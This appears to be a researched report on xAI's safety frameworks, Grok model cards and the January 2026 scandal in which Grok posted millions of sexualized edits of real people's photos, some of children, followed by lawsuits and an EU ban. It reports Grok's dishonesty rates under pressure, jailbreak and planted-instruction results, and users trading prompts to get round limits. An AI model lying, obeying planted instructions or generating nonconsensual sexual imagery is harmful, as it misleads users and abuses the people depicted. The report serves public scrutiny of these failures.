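xAI missed even the lenient limit almost at once. About a week after adopting the framework, it released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers, with a MASK dishonesty rate of 71.9%. Its card explained that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. Those are sensible reasons for worrying less, but the framework made no exception for coding models. AI Lab Watch spotted the breach, and The Information brought it to a wider audience in Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. The timing was awkward for xAI, because California's governor had just signed a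 law that would require the largest AI companies to follow their own safety policies.

### The frameworks of December 2025 and June 2026

xAI rewrote its framework for that law on 30 December 2025. The version that xAI (2025) published kept the MASK limit of less than 1 in 2, and a second limit under which a model may answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also gave the company more room. xAI wrote that the benefits of a release might "outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark", which would have covered Grok Code Fast 1.

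The same document presents Grok's public presence on X as a safety measure, because xAI can watch the replies and respond quickly. Watching them is useful, but it did not prevent the posts of July 2025.

The next version took effect on 30 June 2026. It now follows the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and covers four kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control and large-scale manipulation (xAI, 2026). It is firmer in some ways, as xAI commits to doing a full risk assessment at least once a year and to releasing a model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

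But the new framework drops the earlier numbers. It refers to thresholds, risk tiers and safety margins without giving a figure for any of them, and it does not mention MASK. In Seoul, xAI had agreed to define thresholds, and a note to that agreement adds that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". AI Lab Watch could show that Grok Code Fast 1 broke the earlier rules because its score of 71.9% was above the 50% limit. Nobody outside the company could make such a case under the new framework, and there is less to enforce under a law that holds xAI to its own policy.

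### The cards since Grok 4

xAI's record on system cards has improved more clearly. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) is dated 19 September 2025 and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) 17 November. Both largely repeat the tests from August. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), of 7 April, adds an assessment of harmful manipulation.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, when Musk called the model "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* includes a test of "epistemic bias", which is relevant to that claim. The card for Grok 4.6, five weeks later, has no such test.

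Grok 4.6 came out on 12 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026), and its safety card has the same date. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Website* (2026), a log of changes to the company's site, shows an addition to the list of safety cards that evening. A year earlier, customers had waited six weeks after a model's release for its safety card.

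SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is also far longer, at 40 pages, though its stated main purpose is to describe what the model can do. About eleven pages cover the safety tests, which the table lists alongside those for Grok 4.

| What xAI tested | Grok 4, August 2025 | Grok 4.6, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lying under pressure | 43% (MASK) | 1.9% (MASK-Rectified) |
| Answering harmful requests | 0% | 0.93% |
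| Answering them under jailbreaks | 0–1% | 0.04–3.9%, depending on the test |
| Adopting a user's wrong answer | 7% | 0.04%, on a different test |
| Virology test score | 60–71%, text only | 67.4%, with images |
| Completing harmful multi-step tasks | 14% | no figure |
| Obeying instructions planted by an attacker | 2% | no figure |
| Political bias, from 0 to 1 | 0.36 | no figure |
| Complying with risky hacking requests | no figure | 6.9% |
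| Failing in conversations about self-harm | no figure | 0.84% |

The 43% and 1.9% figures measure different things, although the fall between them looks like the greatest success in the table. MASK-Rectified does not count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. That is a reasonable correction, since the zoo's marketing assistant is arguably acting a part, but it excludes many of the answers that the original test was designed to catch. xAI gives no score for Grok 4.6 under the old rules, so readers can't tell how much of the drop comes from a more honest model. On the new test, Grok 4.6 did worse than Grok 4.5, which lied 0.67% of the time.

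Some of the gaps matter because xAI sells Grok 4.6 mainly for coding and office work, in which the model reads files and takes actions by itself. An attacker can hide instructions in such a file. The August 2025 card reported how often this worked, but the new card has no result for it.

In other places the new card is clearly better. It has separate results for child safety, self-harm and several kinds of weapons, and it compares Grok 4.6 with the previous model even where the new one did worse. On one set of jailbreaks, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. xAI also gave outside evaluators a version of the model without restrictions, and reports that they confirmed its findings on hacking. Five days after publication, xAI corrected several results, including those for MASK and self-harm, and this time it listed the changes.

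xAI writes in the card that Grok 4.6 scores below the "safety thresholds" for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry in the company's framework. The June framework contains no such figures, so readers cannot check the claim. The model's virology score is about three times the 22.1% that xAI gave for human experts a year earlier.

The card also covers less than its length suggests. At launch, Grok 4.6 was available to developers and in office software, and xAI planned to bring it to the consumer apps and X later. The model produces only text, so the card does not cover Grok's image tools.

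Grok 4.7 followed on 21 September. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, reports the company's claim of record results on two safety tests and does not mention a card, though xAI may have published one. The first test, HackerBench, is xAI's own. The second, from an outside company called LatchBio, checks whether a model can refuse disguised requests for dangerous biology while still doing routine laboratory work. xAI reported that Grok 4.6 had been the only model to score above 50% on both measures, which put it ahead of its rivals but also suggests that all the models perform poorly.

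### Outside ratings

The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter that Musk signed, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. According to Nolan, the institute found in the summer of 2025 that every major company, including xAI, lacked a robust safety strategy, though OpenAI and Anthropic had become more open. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, which could explain harsh grading overall but not why it saw progress at some companies and not others.

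Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, assessed Grok's products rather than xAI's documents. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), dated 22 January, covers the mobile app, the website and the @grok account, and rates Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable". Robbie Torney, who runs the organization's AI assessments, said that all chatbots have risks but that Grok was "among the worst we've seen". According to Common Sense Media, Grok could not reliably tell when a user was a teenager, and its Kids Mode did not work. xAI's cards would not have revealed either fault. Even the child-safety test in the Grok 4.6 card measures only whether the model refuses requests involving the sexual abuse of children, not whether the product recognizes when a user is a child.

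## Sexualized images of real people

The tests in xAI's model cards mostly concern what Grok writes, but Grok's largest scandal was over pictures. On 24 December 2025, Musk announced that X users could have Grok edit images and videos. Dupré notes in *Live Coverage*, a timeline of the scandal on the news site Futurism, that users could alter other people's photographs without asking or telling whoever had posted them. Within days, users were tagging the @grok account under photographs and asking it to undress the people in them. Most of those people were women, and some were children. Grok posted the altered pictures publicly in the same thread.

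The public setting encouraged users to go further. According to the news site Zeale, researchers at the company Copyleaks found that users built on one another's requests, a pattern they called "collaboration and competition". A few of the first users were adult content creators trying out the tool. But Rolling Stone reported that the overwhelming majority of the images showed people who had not consented, and Rolling Stone and Reuters each confirmed cases involving girls who appeared to be underage. Some targets were famous, and many were ordinary X users. One woman told The Cut that being targeted felt like a "digital version" of a sexual assault.

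Use of the tool rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, that Grok had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. Musk first commented on the trend on 2 January, with a laughing emoji.

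### What Wired found in January

Wired reported early in the scandal that tools for undressing people in photographs had existed for years, but mostly in obscure corners of the internet. Grok put one on a major social network and made it much easier to use, according to Zeale's summary of the report. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse, similarly told the Times that earlier tools never had "the distribution, ease of use or the integration into a large platform".

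The Times compared Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Grok produced far more material, but the comparison is inexact because it sets sexual videos against still pictures, many of them milder images of women in swimwear.

By 9 January, according to Dupré, Wired had reported that Grok's own website was producing extremely graphic sexual images of people without their consent, some of them apparently children, and doing so for free. This may be Wired's most useful finding, because the images people made on the website were private, and neither victims nor researchers could easily find them. Anyone could see what Grok posted on X, so the company was under pressure to clean that up first.

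### Estimates of the scale

In an early estimate cited by Rolling Stone, researchers put the rate at roughly one nonconsensual sexualized image a minute. The researcher Genevieve Oh later studied Grok's output for 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and estimated that it produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour, more than a hundred times the earlier rate. Part of the difference is probably real growth, since the trend took off between the two estimates.

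Conger and colleagues reported two fuller estimates on 22 January, their own and one from the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

| | The New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images examined | 525,000, posted from 1 to 7 January | a random sample of 20,000 |
| People counted | women | women, men and children |
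| Share that was sexualized | at least 41% | about 65% |
| Estimated total | at least 1.8 million | just over 3 million |

The Times used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether they were sexual. Its reporters then checked a selection by hand and applied the resulting share to the 4.4 million images counted by an analytics company. The Center classified an image as sexual if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. It then estimated the total from the share in its sample.

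The Center's two extra days explain little of the gap. Its figures imply that Grok posted about 4.6 million images over eleven days, only slightly more than the Times counted over nine. Most of the gap must come from what each counted. The Center included men and children, and its definition covered ordinary swimwear, some of which the Times's software may not have counted. The Times also called its figure conservative.

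Neither total is a count of victims. Both methods classify pictures by their content, which doesn't establish whether the person shown is real or consented to the picture. The totals may therefore be too high as estimates of abuse. However, they cover only what Grok posted on X and leave out everything people made on its website and app.

The Center also found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000, and age is hard to judge from a picture, which adds more uncertainty. Musk sued the Center in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January. But the Times reached a total of the same order by a different method, so the Center is not the only source for the scale.

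### What xAI changed

xAI acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" in the first days of January, according to Zeale, but by 7 January it had not suspended image editing or given a date for reforming it. It had moved faster in July 2025, when Grok's text replies stopped on the same day as its worst antisemitic posts. X was doing well in the meantime. On 6 January its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the network's history, though he did not mention the images and other news may have contributed.

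On 8 or 9 January (accounts differ), X limited Grok's image tools to paying users. Conger and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the number of images. Requiring payment may also deter some abusers because it ties an account to a bank card. But subscribers could continue to undress people in images, and everyone else could still use Grok's website, as Wired had shown. Virginia's attorney general later argued that the limit did not stop the abuse and "simply made that generation profitable".

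On 14 January, X announced a stricter change. It had stopped the @grok account from editing images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis", even for subscribers. X added that it and xAI would prevent users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) was broader than the announcement justified, because the worldwide block covered only Grok's account on X.

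Wired, Bellingcat and The Verge tested the change within a day and all reported by 15 January that the Grok app and website still produced photorealistic nude images of real people, including in Britain. The Times found the same gap a week later, so it was probably not just a delay in the new system taking effect. The block mostly worked on X itself, where Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

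The evidence since then comes mainly from lawsuits. In November, Virginia alleged that users could still make such images through the app and website after the January announcement, and that they openly traded prompts to get around Grok's limits while the company was slow to respond. Rankin (2026) notes in the Associated Press report *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* that Virginia's suit and a similar one from Oregon draw heavily on investigative journalism. The suits therefore show that the states' lawyers found the reporting credible, but they are not entirely independent confirmation of it.

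New Mexico's complaint goes further, alleging in the present tense that Grok produces realistic nudes from photographs on X, "no matter how young that individual is", according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026). If the state means that Grok still does this, the claim contradicts what the Times found after the block, and the court will need evidence of when the images were made.

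### Whether users or the company are responsible

Musk responded to the scandal by blaming the people making the requests. On 3 January he wrote that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X said the next day that it removes such content, permanently suspends accounts and works with the police. In November the company, by then calling itself SpaceXSI, told the Associated Press that it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that these people should be prosecuted "to the fullest extent of the law".

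xAI has also taken a user to court. On 14 July 2026 it sued a man who, it alleges, broke its terms of service by using Grok to turn innocent photographs into child sexual abuse material. Maruf, in *Elon Musk's xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*, calls it one of the first suits of its kind by a technology company. The suit also weakens Musk's denial in January, when he said he knew of "literally zero" nude pictures of minors made by Grok. Musk may not have known of any then, and the Center's 101 images do not refute him, since it counted swimwear as well as nudity. But six months later his own company was alleging in court that Grok had made such material.

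xAI has a point in blaming users, but that does not make the company blameless. Users choose the victims and make the requests, and a law that punished only companies would not deter them. The blog post *Grok Is Being Used to Depict Horrific Violence Against Real Women* argues that both users and xAI should be liable, and that xAI was wrong to think a rule against abusive requests could replace limits on its own software. Grok also differs from an ordinary photo editor because it made the pictures on xAI's computers and published them from its own account.

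The best evidence against xAI is the block of 14 January, which sharply reduced one kind of abuse on X. This suggests that xAI could have prevented much of the harm by acting before it launched the tool or in the first days of the trend. Virginia argues that most major AI developers already had such safeguards, and that for Musk's companies "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature".

Some of Virginia's evidence for that is stronger than the rest. It cites xAI's 2023 promise that Grok would answer "spicy questions", but that promise was about a text chatbot, two years before the image scandal. The "spicy mode" that xAI later marketed is more relevant, because Virginia says xAI built it to produce nudity. The published system prompts are also more relevant. They told Grok to "assume good intent" and that words like "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean someone is under age. Because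 the model can't check anyone's age, that instruction resolves doubtful cases in favour of the person asking rather than the person in the photograph, even though it is accurate about everyday English.

### Governments and the courts

On 2 January, India's IT ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it had done about obscene material from Grok. French ministers reported X to prosecutors, who promised an investigation the same day. The European Commission announced an inquiry, and Malaysia and Indonesia imposed temporary bans.

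In the United States, California's attorney general sent xAI a cease and desist letter and gave it five days to confirm what it was doing (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*). More than thirty attorneys general also jointly wrote to the company. They wanted it to make Grok incapable of producing such images, delete the existing ones, act against the users responsible and let everyone on X control whether Grok could edit their content (D.C. Office of the Attorney General, *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*). The last demand would have addressed the original design decision to let strangers edit people's photographs without asking.

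The private suits began in mid-January with Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children. CNN reported in Delouya's *Mother of Elon Musk's son sues his xAI over AI-deepfake images* that her suit accuses Grok of generating sexually explicit images of her. St. Clair had earlier said that users altered a photograph taken when she was 14. xAI sued her in turn, alleging that she broke its terms of service. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, has also sued in federal court, alleging that Grok made and posted sexualized images of her, including some that removed her hijab. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) lists her allegations as unproven.

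Baltimore sued on 24 March, then the largest city to do so, Reuters reported in Stempel's *Baltimore sues Elon Musk's xAI over Grok sexual 'deepfakes'* (2026). Virginia and Oregon followed on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. The two states argue that the companies misled the public about Grok's safeguards, including in X's January announcements. X may reply that its 14 January statement named the @grok account and was accurate about it. A court would then have to decide what an ordinary reader understood. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation and the profits from the alleged conduct.

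On 1 December, New Mexico sued Musk personally, along with xAI, X, SpaceX and related companies. The state alleges that Grok made dozens of sexualized images of New Mexicans, including children, and that managers dismissed repeated warnings from employees, testers and users. It also alleges that xAI trained Grok on photographs from X without notice or consent, and that the companies tried to attract children under 13 without effective age checks. *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children* (Faisal, 2026) lists six legal claims, including unfair trade practices and public nuisance.

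The warnings could matter most, because the state wants $5,000 for each wilful violation and would have to show that the companies knew what they were doing. If the court counted only the dozens of images, the penalties would total a few hundred thousand dollars, a small sum for SpaceX. The state's demands for the companies' profits and a permanent court order could cost them far more. New Mexico recently won a jury verdict against Meta under the same law, so the threat is serious. Bot Mutiny found no response from the defendants and no hearing date as of 3 December.

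### The EU ban

European Union lawmakers and member states responded in May 2026 by agreeing on a law to ban AI systems that generate sexualized deepfakes, after what Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) described as global outrage over Grok. The ban has applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Michael McNamara, who helped steer the law through Parliament, called it "an outright ban on AI nudification apps" in the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement.

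The text is narrower than that. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) covers realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. A company may not offer a system whose purpose is to make such material. It also may not offer a general tool like Grok if two things are true:

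- The tool's design makes such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification.
- The tool lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

Users break the law only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material. Under the regulation, both a company and its users can therefore be responsible. xAI could hardly call the misuse unforeseeable after January, so any case against it would probably depend on its safeguards. xAI would struggle to defend those safeguards if Grok's website still worked as Wired and others found it did in January.

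But the regulation would not have stopped much of what happened on X. It exempts realistic pictures of partly naked people if they show neither intimate parts nor explicit activity, so it allows an ordinary bikini picture of an adult even if she finds it humiliating. The Center's total of 3 million includes many pictures of people in swimwear or underwear. xAI's rule of 14 January is stricter on this point, though only on X.

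Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). The Brussels Times reported in *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) that, in the week before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it. On 3 December, NewsIreland.EU reported in *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification websites.
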